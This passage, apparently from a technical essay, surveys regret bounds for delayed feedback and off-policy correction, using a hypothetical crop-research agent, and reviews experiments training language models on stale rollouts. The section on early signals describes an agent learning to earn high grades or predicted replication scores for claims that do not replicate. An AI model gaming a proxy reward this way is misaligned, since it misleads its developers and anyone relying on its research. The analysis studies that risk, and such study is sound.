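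Zimmert and Seldin conjectured that their algorithm would also do well when rates are stable. Masoudian, Zimmert and Seldin proved such a result for a slightly modified version in 2022 and improved it in 2024. Schlisselberg and colleagues compared the bounds in 2025 and reported that delay still adds a lot to the 2024 bound in a stable field. With a gap of 0.2 between the best direction and the other nine, the delay terms in that bound come to about 2,900 for the crop agent, ignoring constants, compared with about 50 for Schlisselberg and colleagues' own algorithm.

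Their algorithm starts by assuming that the field is stable, and keeps checking that assumption:

1. Run successive elimination, as in a stable field.
2. As verdicts arrive, check that each active direction's average stays near its earlier confidence interval and that the total loss is no larger than a stable field could produce.
3. Keep making occasional claims in dropped directions. If a direction still looks bad after enough of these, halve its probability. If it looks much better than when the agent dropped it, double the probability.
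4. If a check in step 2 fails, or if one dropped direction does surprisingly well too many times, switch for the rest of the horizon to an algorithm designed for arbitrary change.

The limit in step 4 is $3\log T$ surprises, or about 21 for the slow agent, so an occasional lucky run in a stable field doesn't trigger a switch. The constants in the check on total loss are so large that, with ten directions, the check could not fail until the agent had made roughly 12 million claims. The algorithm establishes what is possible in theory, but anyone building an agent would need to choose tighter limits and test them.

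An algorithm like this suits a research agent better than either specialised kind, if only because it keeps testing the directions it has dropped. However, its guarantee in a shifting field is weaker than it sounds, because it is relative to the best fixed direction. In the coin-toss example, that direction has 886 replications, while an agent that could pick a working direction every half-year would have almost 1,200.

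A stricter standard compares the agent with whichever direction is best at each moment. Vernade, György and Mann (2020), in *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations*, use it for fields that stay stable for a while and then change abruptly. If there are $\Gamma$ changes and the agent learns only from verdicts, its worst-case regret is at least of the order of

$$\sqrt{K(\Gamma+1)T} + (\Gamma+1)\,d$$

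or $T$, if that is smaller. The agent has to pay for the wait again after every change, because the verdicts then in the pipeline describe the old field. With three changes in 60 months, the formula gives about 700 out of 1,200 claims. If the field changes every six months, the delay term alone reaches 1,200 and the agent can't learn anything useful. An algorithm that forgets old verdicts is a natural choice for such a field, but it can't get new ones any sooner.

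### Early signals

An agent could shorten the wait by learning from an intermediate signal, an observation that arrives soon after a claim is made and carries information about the later verdict. Suppose an AI replicator grades each claim from A to E on the day the agent makes it. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, worked out when such grades help. In their model, the research direction affects the verdict only through the grade. If 80% of grade-A claims about light schedules replicate, then 80% of grade-A claims about soil bacteria must too.

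Their method, MetaBIO, works with any algorithm designed for delayed verdicts:

1. Let the algorithm choose a direction, make the claim, and note its grade.
2. If at least $d$ verdicts have arrived for earlier claims with that grade, give the algorithm their average straight away, as if it were the verdict. Add a small allowance in the grade's favour for sampling error.
3. If not, wait for the claim's own verdict, and then give the algorithm the updated average for the grade.

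If the link between grades and verdicts is stable, the worst-case regret over a long horizon is of the order of

$$\sqrt{\big(K+\min(S,d)\big)T}$$

where $S$ is the number of possible signals, here five. This would reduce the crop agent's regret from about 395 to about 134. The link between directions and grades can change in any way at all. If claims about soil bacteria suddenly start to earn better grades, the agent notices the same day, and it already knows what the grades are worth.

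But the agent first has to learn what the grades are worth, and this formula doesn't account for that learning. Esposito and colleagues also proved a lower bound of the order of $(d+1)\sqrt{S}$ or the rate without signals, whichever is smaller. For the crop agent the bound is about 270, so the grades would help much less than the first formula suggests. If all five grades are equally common, MetaBIO needs 600 verdicts before it can use each grade immediately, and the 600th arrives in month 36. In the worst case, the analysis allows up to $2Sd$ claims to wait for their verdicts, which is all 1,200 of the agent's claims.

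Signals are worth more to an agent with a longer horizon. Over 20 years at the same speed, the rate without signals would be about 790, while the two terms with signals would each be about 270. Speed alone doesn't bring this benefit, because the regret per claim with five grades still has a floor of about $\sqrt{S}\,L/H$. Over 60 months that floor is 0.22, compared with 0.32 without grades.

In simulations of 10,000 rounds with four actions, three signals and delays of 50 to 200, MetaBIO had much lower regret than the same underlying algorithm without signals. In another test with eight actions and a delay of 100, its advantage shrank as the number of signals rose from 4 to 12. With 14 signals and a delay of 4, MetaBIO did worse than the algorithm that ignored signals.

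To avoid that loss, Esposito and colleagues designed a version that ignores signals until the accumulated delay is large enough to make using them worthwhile. Their simulations set the threshold at $S$ times $T$, which the crop agent would reach after about 110 claims, before its first verdict. Their proof uses a much higher threshold, which the agent would not reach in 1,200 claims at 95% confidence.

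### Signals when the field changes abruptly

Vernade and colleagues studied the same kind of model earlier, for systems that recommend books and other media. A download is an early signal, and the system finds out much later whether the customer read the book. A book's popularity can change suddenly, but they assume that the chance of a customer reading it after downloading it stays the same.

Their algorithm uses only recent rounds to estimate how often each action produces each signal, because those frequencies can change, but it uses all the feedback received so far to estimate what each signal is worth, which is assumed to be fixed. It then combines optimistic versions of both estimates and picks the action with the highest result.

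The algorithm was tested over 8,000 rounds with four actions and three signals, whose average rewards were 0.8, 0.4 and 0.2. The best action changed after 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 rounds, and the reward arrived 100, 500 or 1,000 rounds late. At every delay, the algorithm and a Bayesian variant had lower regret than two confidence-bound rules that ignored signals, one of which used only recent rewards. The regret of those two rules grew in proportion to the number of rounds. A third rule ignored signals but was given the exact times of the changes, and its regret also grew in proportion to the number of rounds when the delay was large.

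The advantage would probably be smaller for the crop agent. The delay term in Vernade and colleagues' bound is of the order of $Sd$ with signals and $(\Gamma+1)d$ without them, so it is smaller with signals only when $\Gamma+1$, the number of changes in the field plus one, exceeds $S$, the number of signals. With five grades and three changes, the terms are about 600 and 480. Vernade and colleagues left open whether large numbers of signals really worsen performance or their analysis is too pessimistic.

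### When the agent learns to earn the signal

All of these gains disappear if the agent learns to earn higher grades for claims that are no more likely to replicate. Suppose that 80% of grade-A claims replicate and 30% of all others do. Claims about light schedules earn an A 80% of the time and claims about soil bacteria 40% of the time, which gives their usual replication rates of 0.7 and 0.5. Then the agent finds a way of writing up soil-bacteria studies that earns an A 95% of the time, although only half of them replicate, as before. MetaBIO now estimates a replication rate of 0.775 for soil bacteria and 0.7 for light schedules, so the agent moves to soil bacteria.

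Even after six months, the verdicts don't correct this. As failures come in, the average for grade A falls towards 0.51. MetaBIO credits verdicts to grades and not to directions, so the estimated value of light schedules also falls, because most of their claims earn an A. It ends up at about 0.47, against 0.50 for soil bacteria, so the agent stays with soil bacteria and loses 0.2 replications per claim for as long as it works.

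The agent could prevent this by keeping a separate average for every combination of direction and grade. But that makes 50 signals instead of five, which raises the $(d+1)\sqrt{S}$ term to about 860. This is more than the rate without any signals, so the benefit is no longer guaranteed.

More generally, Esposito and colleagues proved that if the worth of each signal can change arbitrarily, the worst-case rate is $\sqrt{(K+d)T}$, the same as without signals. Their example has two signals, one that only the best or worst direction produces and one that all the others produce. The agent learns from the signal only which of these it chose, which it already knew, so it still has to wait to find out whether the choice was good.

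The theorems apply when an agent earns more A's because it runs better studies, as long as claims with an A still replicate 80% of the time. Checking this requires tracking the replication rate of grade-A claims over time in each research direction, and a fall would show up only after the usual wait for replication results.

Vernade and colleagues tested a milder failure, in which the signal is sometimes meaningless but nobody is gaming it. In a fixed share of rounds, they drew the signal at random and made the reward depend directly on the action. With two actions, no delay and a share of 10%, their algorithm did about as well as an ordinary confidence-bound rule. When the share was 30% and the direct rewards made the other action better, the ordinary rule found that action but their algorithm did not. With four actions, a changing environment, a delay of 500 and a small share, their algorithm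 beat the rules that ignored signals. At 50% and above, none of the methods they tried could learn the task.

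## Theorems for rewards that arrive after the policy has changed

In the theorems so far, late verdicts went out of date only when the field changed. Training on verdicts also changes the research agent's own behaviour. Whether a reward earned under an earlier policy is still good evidence depends on what the agent uses it to estimate.

In the crop agent's seed-coating studies, the share of pot trials fell from 30% to 2%. Suppose that 12% of pot trials and 52% of field trials replicate, and that neither rate changes. The early claims then replicate 40% of the time overall, and the current ones will replicate about 51% of the time. As in a stable field, a late verdict on a field trial still counts in full towards estimating the 52%. The overall rate of 40% is also accurate, but only for claims made under the old policy. If soil-bacteria claims replicate 50% of the time, an agent that compares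 the overall rates will drop seed coatings just after they have become the better direction.

### What to store with each claim

To correct for the change in policy, the agent needs a record that it can only make at the time of the claim. For each decision behind the claim, it should record the situation it faced, the action it took, and the probability its policy gave to that action. The correction needs all three because it compares how likely the old and current policies are to take the same action in the same situation. The action alone doesn't reveal the old probability, because a claim from a pot trial looks the same whether the agent chose pots 30% or 90% of the time.

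The record should also name the version of the policy, so that developers who have kept the old weights can recompute anything they did not record. The probabilities take little space, at one number per decision. Jin, Lancewicki and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Regret for Adversarial MDP with Delayed Bandit Feedback*, point out that algorithms for delayed feedback in changing environments already keep the old probabilities until the feedback arrives.

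### Crediting an old verdict to the current policy

Suppose the agent skips the correction and trains on old verdicts as if its current policy had earned them. Let $p$ be the share of seed-coating trials that it now runs in pots. In the simplest training method, each successful pot trial raises the log-odds of choosing pots in proportion to $1-p$, and each successful field trial lowers them in proportion to $p$. With prompt verdicts, the average push towards pots is

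$$0.12\,p(1-p) - 0.52\,(1-p)\,p = -0.4\,p(1-p)$$

which is always negative, so the agent moves away from pots. With verdicts from the early months, successful pot trials make up 0.3 × 0.12 = 0.036 of all claims and successful field trials 0.7 × 0.52 = 0.364, whatever the agent does now. The average push becomes

$$0.036\,(1-p) - 0.364\,p = 0.036 - 0.4\,p$$

This is positive whenever $p$ is below 9%. Since $p$ is currently 2%, the agent would start running more pot trials again, even though field trials replicate more than four times as often. Without a correction, training makes the agent copy the mix of its past successes, which contains many pot trials only because the old policy ran so many.

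### Importance weights

Multiplying each old verdict by its importance weight corrects this error, because multiplying and dividing by the same number changes nothing:

$$\sum_a \pi_{\text{now}}(a)\,r(a) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,r(a)$$

where $\pi_{\text{now}}(a)$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}(a)$ are the two policies' probabilities of action $a$, and $r(a)$ is its replication rate. The left side is the rate of the current policy, and the right side is an average over claims that the old policy made. Field trials get a weight of 0.98/0.70 = 1.4, alongside the 0.07 for pot trials. The weighted average of the early verdicts is 0.51, as it should be, and the push on pots is negative again.

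Most claims result from many decisions, and the weight is then a product:

$$w = \prod_{i=1}^{h}\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a_i \mid s_i)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

where $a_i$ is the action the agent took in situation $s_i$ and $h$ is the number of decisions. The probability of the whole sequence also depends on how the world responded, such as whether the seedlings survived transplanting. But that part is the same for both policies and cancels, as Kulkarni, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing Feedback Delays to Non-Delayed Adversarial MDPs*, point out. The agent can therefore compute the weight without knowing anything about plants.

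Multiplying the ratios can quickly make a claim's weight very large or very small. Suppose each decision has two options, which the old policy chose equally often and the current policy chooses 60% and 40% of the time. The two ratios are 1.2 and 0.8. If a claim came from ten decisions that are all 1.2 times as likely now, its weight is about 6.2. If all ten are 0.8 times as likely, its weight is about 0.11, and the verdict hardly counts. After 100 decisions, the two extremes are about 83 million and nearly zero.

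The weights still average 1, so a few claims end up with most of the total. A standard rule of thumb divides the number of verdicts by the average squared weight to estimate the equivalent number of unweighted verdicts. In this example, 1,000 verdicts are equivalent to about 680 if each claim involves ten decisions, but only 20 if each involves 100. A language model makes a separate decision for every word or fragment of a word it writes, so a small change in its policy can make the weights for a whole paper useless.

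The weights also require that the verdict has not influenced the current policy. A late verdict meets this condition the first time the agent trains on it, because it arrives after the policy has taken its current form. Jin and colleagues' proof depends on this. The condition fails if the agent reuses the verdict, because training on it has already moved the policy towards whatever happened to succeed. Kulkarni and colleagues avoid the problem by evaluating each policy with data from later episodes.

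### Clipping the weights

Clipping sets a ceiling on the weights so that no single verdict can dominate. It makes the estimates steadier but biased.

Suppose the agent hid the treatments from the people measuring its plants in 10% of its old studies, and now does so in 90%. Blinded studies replicate 60% of the time and others 40%, so the current policy's rate is 0.58. A blinded study from the old policy has a weight of 9. Among 100 old claims, about ten are blinded, and one more success among them raises the estimate by nine percentage points. With a ceiling of 2, the same success raises it by two points, but the estimate itself falls to

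$$0.1 \times 2 \times 0.6 + 0.9 \times 0.11 \times 0.4 \approx 0.16$$

Much of that error arises because the clipped weights no longer average 1. Dividing the estimate by their average, 0.3, gives 0.53, which is the replication rate of a policy that blinds two-thirds of its studies. The adjusted estimate therefore describes a policy between the old one and the current one. A higher ceiling moves the estimate closer to the current policy and makes it noisier.

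If the policy changes slowly enough, the agent can avoid both problems. Kulkarni and colleagues limit each update so that, for a while, no sequence of decisions is more than twice as likely under the old policy as under the new one. Their algorithm then keeps each later episode with probability equal to half the ratio of its likelihood under the old policy to its likelihood under the new one. On average it keeps half the episodes, and these have the same distribution as episodes from the old policy.

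They use this to estimate how often an old policy reaches a given situation, such as an infected greenhouse, without a model of infection. If the old policy reaches it 5% of the time, a kept episode with an infected greenhouse turns up after about 40 attempts on average. Half the number of attempts is therefore an estimate of 1/0.05 = 20, the factor that the algorithm needs. The estimate is ready only several episodes later, so the method adds its own delay to the feedback. The extra regret from this delay is of the same order as the error from noisy estimates, apart from a factor of $h$.

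### Claims that take several decisions

Theorists model a chain of decisions as a Markov decision process, in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. Each claim is one episode of $h$ decisions. The agent can meet $X$ different situations and has $A$ possible actions in each. The chance that an action leads from one situation to another stays fixed, but in the adversarial version the rewards can change arbitrarily from one claim to the next. Regret is the difference between the total reward of the best single policy for the whole period and the agent's total reward.

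Lancewicki, Rosenberg and Mansour (2020), in *Learning Adversarial Markov Decision Processes with Delayed Feedback*, keep the old and current policies apart. When a verdict arrives, their algorithm does the following:

1. Estimate how good each action was in each situation for the policy that made the claim.
2. Use that estimate to shift the current policy in each situation, with exponential weights as in Exp3.

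When a delayed reward arrives, the agent updates its current policy with values from the old one, and the error is roughly proportional to how far the policy has moved since. If the agent also learns what every other action would have earned, the regret is of the order of $\sqrt{T+D}$, where $D$ is the sum of the delays over $T$ claims. If it sees only the verdicts on its own claims, the proven bound is weaker, of the order of $(T+D)^{2/3}$. For the crop agent, with 1,200 claims and a delay of 120 on each, and ignoring the factors for $h$, $X$ and $A$, the first comes to about 380 and the second to about 2,760, which is more than twice the number of claims.

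They also tested the algorithm on a grid where an agent had to walk from one corner to the other, with delays of about ten episodes. The algorithm did much better than running separate copies in parallel, and better than treating every delay as if it were the longest.

### The delay-adapted estimator

Jin and colleagues closed most of the gap between the two rates by changing the estimate itself. Suppose the old policy reached a certain situation and took a certain action in 2% of claims, the current policy does so in 30%, and an old claim that included it has just failed to replicate. The usual estimated loss, 1/0.02 = 50, lands on an action that the agent now takes often, so one verdict can shift the policy violently. Their delay-adapted estimator divides by whichever probability is larger:

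$$\hat\ell = \frac{\ell}{\max(p_{\text{old}},\,p_{\text{now}}) + \gamma}$$

where $\ell$ is the observed loss, 1 for a failure here, and $\gamma$ is a small constant that limits extreme values. In practice the agent uses cautious upper estimates of the two probabilities, because it doesn't know exactly how the world responds. The estimated loss is now about 3.3.

Multiplying the usual estimate by $p_{\text{now}}$ gives the importance weight $p_{\text{now}}/p_{\text{old}}$. Doing the same with the new estimate gives that weight clipped to at most 1, if $\gamma$ is ignored.

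Like any clipping, this biases the estimate. In the example the average estimate is 0.02/0.30, or 7%, of the true loss, so the agent underestimates the losses of actions it has come to favour. Jin and colleagues proved that the total bias grows at about the same rate as the extra loss from acting on outdated policies, which the regret already includes. Dividing by $p_{\text{now}}$ alone would not work, because for an action whose probability had fallen from 30% to 2%, the average estimate would be fifteen times the true loss.

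Their regret bound, apart from logarithms, is

$$R(T) = O\left(h^2X\sqrt{AT} + (hXA)^{1/4}\,h\sqrt{D}\right)$$

The total delay is under the square root, as it is for bandits in a shifting field. The theorem assumes that only the rewards are late, which suits a research agent because it knows immediately what it did. It also assumes that an opponent fixes the rewards and delays in advance, so the delay can depend on the outcome.

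The proof is harder than for bandits because the actions in different situations affect each other. In a bandit, a failure in one direction makes the agent more likely to choose each of the others. But if the agent runs field trials only after a pot trial, a failure that makes pot trials less likely also makes field trials less likely.

*Delay-Adapted Policy Optimization and Improved Regret for Adversarial MDP* (2023) carried the estimator over to policy optimisation, the family of methods that adjusts the policy directly and includes those used to train language models. Kulkarni and colleagues then reached

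$$R(T) = O\left(h^{5/2}\sqrt{XAT} + h^3\sqrt{D}\right)$$

again apart from logarithms. This was the first bound to match the best possible dependence on $X$, $A$, $T$ and $D$ together. For problems with too many situations to list, they proved a similar bound in which situations share $n$ features, with a delay term of $n^{3/2}h^3\sqrt{D}$.

Their algorithm discards any verdict that arrives more than about $\sqrt{D}/h$ claims late. For the crop agent, which makes $h = 10$ decisions per claim, that limit is about 38 claims. All its verdicts arrive 120 claims late, so the algorithm would discard every one. For the algorithm to keep them, the agent would have to work for more than $h^2 = 100$ times the lag, which is more than 50 years if the lag is six months.

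### When the rewards are stable

If replication rates stay fixed, an agent can learn by counting what followed each action in each situation. What follows an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, so data from old policies needn't be reweighted. *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi, 2021) proves that delay then adds a one-time amount to the regret. The proof assumes that delays are independent draws from one distribution with a finite average, which rules out replications that never finish. Unlike the work of Jin and colleagues, it allows the whole record of an episode to arrive late, not only the reward.

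They compared two ways of using the data. An active agent recomputes its policy whenever feedback arrives. A lazy agent waits until its count for some action in some situation has grown by a fraction $1/\alpha$, and then recomputes. For the lazy agent,

$$R(T) = O\left(\Big(1+\frac{1}{\alpha}\Big)R_0(T) + \frac{h^2XA\,\mathbb{E}[d]}{\log(1+1/\alpha)}\right)$$

where $R_0(T)$ is the regret bound without delay and $\mathbb{E}[d]$ the average delay. With $\alpha$ = 1 the agent waits for a count to double, which doubles the undelayed part. With $\alpha$ = 10, the undelayed part grows by only a tenth, but the delay term is about seven times larger. If only the rewards are late, they expect the delay term to fall to $hXA\,\mathbb{E}[d]$ and proved this for one algorithm.

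In simulations with delays averaging up to 500 episodes, the active agent did best, and a lazy agent with a large $\alpha$ did almost as well. The lazy agent with $\alpha$ = 1 was the least sensitive to how the delays varied. Howson and colleagues think this is because most feedback returns before that agent changes its policy.

Lancewicki and colleagues had already proved a similar result in their 2020 paper, using the longest delay instead of the average. Their bound for policy optimisation in the same stable setting kept the $\sqrt{D}$ term. They suspected a term of this kind isn't necessary when rewards are stable, since the proof that it is unavoidable uses rewards that change every $d$ episodes. Their results still favour an agent that learns the replication rates over one that uses each verdict only to adjust its policy.

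### One decision that depends on the circumstances

In a contextual bandit, the agent makes one decision per claim after seeing some facts about the case, such as the crop, the season and the budget. A policy is a rule that uses those facts to choose a direction. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Levy, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem when an opponent can choose the facts and the delays.

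If the agent picks from a list of $N$ policies, they proved a regret of the order of

$$\sqrt{KT\log N} + \sqrt{D\log N}$$

and showed that no algorithm can do better, apart from constants. Their estimator adapts the one from Jin and colleagues. When a verdict arrives, the agent looks up the facts of the old case and works out how likely it would be to choose the same direction in that case today. Without the stored facts, it could not do this.

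The running time grows with the length of the list, so they also studied an agent that learns to predict the loss from the facts and the direction. They constructed a problem in which the predictor makes no errors when its data are up to date, but a delay of a single round makes the agent lose a constant amount per claim. The regret stays under control only if the predictions are accurate and also change little from one round to the next. The delay term is then $\sqrt{d_{\max}D\beta}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the longest delay and $\beta$ limits the total squared change in the predictions.

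This result also requires verdicts to arrive in the order the agent made the claims. That is unlikely for replications, given how widely their durations varied in the cancer project.

The table compares the delay terms, leaving out logarithms and constants. Every result except the last two concerns claims with several decisions.

| Source | Rewards | Other main assumptions | Delay term |
|---|---|---|---|
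| Lancewicki and colleagues (2020) | May change arbitrarily | Agent also learns how other actions would have done | $h^2\sqrt{D}$ |
| Lancewicki and colleagues (2020) | May change arbitrarily | Agent sees only its own rewards | $h^2D^{2/3}$ |
| Jin and colleagues | May change arbitrarily | Only rewards are late | $(hXA)^{1/4}h\sqrt{D}$ |
| Kulkarni and colleagues | May change arbitrarily | Only rewards are late | $h^3\sqrt{D}$ |
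| Howson and colleagues (2021), lazy agent | Stable | Independent delays with a finite average | $h^2XA\,\mathbb{E}[d]$ |
| Levy and colleagues, list of policies | May change arbitrarily | One decision per claim | $\sqrt{D\log N}$ |
| Levy and colleagues, learned predictor | Stable for given facts | Verdicts arrive in order; predictions change slowly | $\sqrt{d_{\max}D\beta}$ |

These theorems show how the loss scales, but they guarantee nothing for an agent that makes 1,200 claims. With ten decisions per claim, 50 situations and two actions, the first term in Jin and colleagues' bound is already about 245,000.

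### Discarding, reweighting and reusing stale rewards

A research agent that trains every month can't discard every stale reward, because it would soon have no verdicts left to learn from. Discarding only the most delayed ones does limited harm. If the agent ignores verdicts that arrive more than $\beta$ claims late, where $\beta$ is now a cut-off, each ignored verdict adds more than $\beta$ to the total delay $D$. There can be at most $D/\beta$ of them, as Lancewicki and colleagues pointed out.

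The agent could also change its policy less often, so that more verdicts apply to the policy still in use. If it keeps each version for 12 months, the verdicts on the first six months of claims arrive before the next update. Over 60 months, that allows only four updates before the end, and the verdicts on the other half of the claims still arrive one update late. If the wait were 45 months, the average in the cancer project, the agent could update once.

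Reweighting works well when the weights cover few decisions. With weights of 1.4 for field trials and 0.07 for pots, 200 of the early seed-coating verdicts are worth about 146 unweighted ones. If the weights covered every word of the 200 papers, the verdicts would probably be worth less than one unweighted verdict. A developer could therefore weight only the decisions that matter most for replication, such as the direction, the site and the number of plants. This introduces an error if the policy has also changed in some other way that affects replication, for instance by running more analyses and reporting the best one.

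The agent needs no weights when it reuses the verdicts to estimate which kinds of study replicate. Of the 200 early claims, 140 came from field trials, and the agent can use their verdicts to estimate the 52% replication rate with a standard error of about four percentage points. The number of decisions behind each paper doesn't matter. The agent can estimate many rates at once with logistic regression on the features of each claim. In a 2023 paper, Howson and colleagues fitted such a model only to the claims whose verdicts had arrived, with a penalty that keeps the coefficients small. The penalty lets the agent use the model from the first round, without a period of random exploration.

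Such an estimate can also guide a language model's training. On the day the agent makes a claim, it receives a predicted chance that the claim will replicate, and it trains on that prediction before its policy changes. This gives the agent a prompt reward based on older evidence. But the prediction is an early signal like the grades in the previous section, so the agent may learn to earn high predictions for claims that don't replicate.

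Reuse is therefore the best default when waits are long, if the features capture what makes a claim replicate. Reweighting suits an agent whose policy has changed only slightly and who makes few important decisions. Neither method helps if the old policy never tried what the agent does now.

### When a new model replaces the old one

During a wait of several years, a developer will probably replace the agent's underlying model, perhaps more than once. The theorems for changing policies don't cover these replacements, because they assume that the learning algorithm moves the policy in small, controlled steps.

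Importance weights are almost useless here because, for nearly every old paper, the new model would be far less likely than the old one to write it word for word. If the two models split text into different units, their probabilities can't be compared one decision at a time. Training the new model directly on the old rewards would teach it to imitate the old model's successes.

Old verdicts are still evidence about the research directions, but a direction's replication rate depends partly on which model does the research. Suppose 160 of the old model's 400 seed-coating claims replicated, a rate of 40%, give or take about five percentage points. If the developer thinks the new model's rate could differ by up to ten points either way, the margin becomes 15 points. About 43 verdicts on the new model's own claims would give the same margin, so the old verdicts have lost roughly nine-tenths of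 their value as evidence. They are still worth using at the start, before any verdicts on the new model's claims arrive.

The developer can also use the old claims to train a predictor, because a verdict on a paper stays true after the model that wrote it is replaced. This works only if weak claims show the same signs in both models. A predictor that learned to spot the old model's small samples may miss a new model's habit of choosing unusually uniform plants, whose results don't carry over to other fields. The developer would find out only after the full wait for verdicts on the new model's claims.

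## Experiments that train language models on stale data

Engineers have trained language models on answers that the same model wrote up to 95 updates earlier, because training on slightly old data is faster. Their experiments show how a real model behaves when its data are stale, which the theorems can't. In most of them the model solves mathematics problems and a program scores each answer almost at once, so the reward isn't late even though the answer is old.

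### Why models train on old answers

In these experiments, the model writes answers, called rollouts, to a batch of problems, a checker scores them, and a trainer updates the model's weights. If the trainer waits for the whole batch, most of the hardware sits idle because a few answers are far longer than the rest. In one run in *DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the average answer at step 100 had 3,536 tokens (words or parts of words) and the longest had 30,720. A processor writing an average answer would have been idle for 88% of the time needed to write the longest one.

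Asynchronous reinforcement learning removes that wait. Some processors keep generating answers while others update the weights, and the first group receives new weights only occasionally. By the time an answer reaches the trainer, the weights that produced it are out of date by some number of updates, called the policy lag. DORA, a training system from the Chinese company Meituan, runs several versions of the weights at once, so that the version that starts an answer also finishes it. With a 32-billion-parameter model on 64 graphics processors, DORA cut the time per step from about 23 minutes to about 15.

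Other systems switch a half-written answer to the new weights, and one answer then has parts of different ages. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, therefore average the lag over the answer's $n$ tokens and split it in two:

$$\bar{k} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c - v_i) + (j - c)$$

Here $v_i$ is the version that wrote token $i$, $c$ is the trainer's version when the answer was finished, and $j$ is its version when it uses the answer. The first term is the generation lag, which builds up while the model writes, and the second is the waiting lag. Suppose version 10 wrote the first half of an answer and version 12 the second half, and the trainer was at version 12 when the answer was finished and at version 17 when it used the answer. The generation lag is then 1, the waiting lag is 5, and the policy lag is 6. A research agent's claim could have both kinds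 of lag, because the agent may be updated during a study that lasts a growing season, before the wait for the verdict begins.

### Lags of up to eight updates

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They varied only $k$, the maximum policy lag of the answers used for training. Over the first 400 updates, larger values of $k$ slowed learning, most clearly at $k$ = 8. Hu and colleagues saw a milder effect when they trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same problems for 100 steps. Runs with lag limits of 1 and 3 both stayed close to synchronous training, though the run with a limit of 3 improved moderately more slowly.

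Much of the lag in Li and colleagues' runs was avoidable. The model wrote answers faster than the trainer could use them, so finished answers piled up and aged by one update at every step. Their method, PACE, discards the surplus, starting with the stalest answers. If the pool holds $N$ answers and the target is $N^*$, it aims to reject a share $(N - N^*)/N$. When measuring staleness, PACE counts waiting lag in full but counts generation lag for less if newer weights would still give the early part of the answer about the same probability.

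Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 41.3% with PACE, 41.1% with synchronous training and 36.3% with unfiltered asynchronous training, measured at each method's best checkpoint within 300 updates. An update took 28 seconds with PACE and 97 seconds with synchronous training.

Discarding answers by age alone can distort the training data. Hard problems need longer answers, which take longer to write and so are older when they reach the trainer. When Li and colleagues ranked answers by lag alone, the model's training reward rose above that of synchronous training. They suspect the filter had left easier problems in the training data.

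### A gap that came from harder problems

Hu and colleagues found a related pattern in their logs, where 58.9% of answers with no lag were correct, compared with 55.6% of answers that were one update old. When they sorted the problems into four groups by difficulty, the two rates differed by at most about 0.6 percentage points within each group. They concluded that the older answers were correct less often only because they came from harder problems.

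The grouping is weaker evidence than it seems. They measured a problem's difficulty by the share of the model's 16 answers that were correct, and then apparently compared the accuracy of those same answers. Answers grouped by their pass rate will have similar pass rates whatever caused the original gap.

Their conclusion is probably still right. The model improved by only about 0.11 percentage points per step, so one update of lag should account for only about that much of the 3.3-point gap. The older answers were also 47% longer at the median, as one would expect if the problems were harder. This is a mild form of outcome-dependent delay.

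Both percentages describe the answers used in training and don't measure how much the model learned from them. The evidence on learning comes from the comparison of training runs, in which a lag of 3 slowed progress a little.

### When training collapses

In some runs the model improves for a while and then loses most of what it learned within a few updates. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examines when this happens. GRPO, the training method in most of these experiments, has the model write several answers to each problem and rewards each answer based on how it compares with the others.

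They trained two Llama-3.2 models, with 1 and 3 billion parameters, on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model copies that wrote solutions received new weights every $S$ = 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the policy lag rose from 0 to $S-1$ and then reset. They tried four learning rates, which set how far an update moves the weights, at each interval, and later added some lower rates at $S$ = 32 for the larger model.

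| Updates between refreshes ($S$) | Highest learning rate without collapse | Lowest learning rate with collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 16 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 32 | 0.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Song and colleagues conclude that the largest stable learning rate falls roughly as $1/S$. They attribute this to the optimiser keeping the size of each step close to the learning rate, $\eta$, so the policy can move up to about $S\eta$ over the $S$ steps between refreshes. They prove that, under certain smoothness conditions, the error from using old answers grows no faster than that distance. To explain collapse, they also explicitly assume that the error pushes the policy further in the direction it has just moved, so the drift compounds from one refresh to the next.

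The three rows of the table don't determine the law very precisely. A learning rate that fell as either $S^{-0.6}$ or $S^{-1.3}$ would fit them.

When a run collapsed, it did so after 32 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and after 320 at 10⁻⁷, whatever the interval, so the learning rate times the number of updates was 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ in both cases. For Qwen3-8B, which was tested only at $S$ = 16, the product was twice as large. Lowering the learning rate can therefore postpone a collapse without preventing it. At $S$ = 32 and a rate of 10⁻⁷, a run could go on for 300 updates and still collapse.

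The pattern looks neat partly because they dated each collapse by the first refreshed version of the model that showed it, so at $S$ = 32 every date is a multiple of 32. Most settings also had only one run, though three runs of the larger model at $S$ = 32 gave the same dates. The stable runs are better evidence for the pattern. At $S$ = 32 and rates of 0.5 to 0.8 × 10⁻⁷, the larger model trained for about 1,400 updates without collapsing, more than twice as long as an unstable run could have lasted under the pattern.

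### Limiting the effect of old answers

GRPO normally includes a safeguard called clipping, borrowed from an older method, PPO. Once an action has become 20% more or less likely than it was under the old policy, the training objective no longer rewards moving it further in that direction. Yang, Shi and colleagues argue in *Stale but Stable* (2026) that a single limit works poorly for asynchronous training, because the probabilities of most tokens have hardly changed while those of a few have changed a lot.

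The SAT method tightens the limit for the 10% of tokens whose importance weights are furthest from 1 on a logarithmic scale. It cuts the limit from 20% to 10% for a token just past the threshold for this group, and to 4% for a token twice as far from 1. The tighter limit applies only to changes that take the policy further from the old one.

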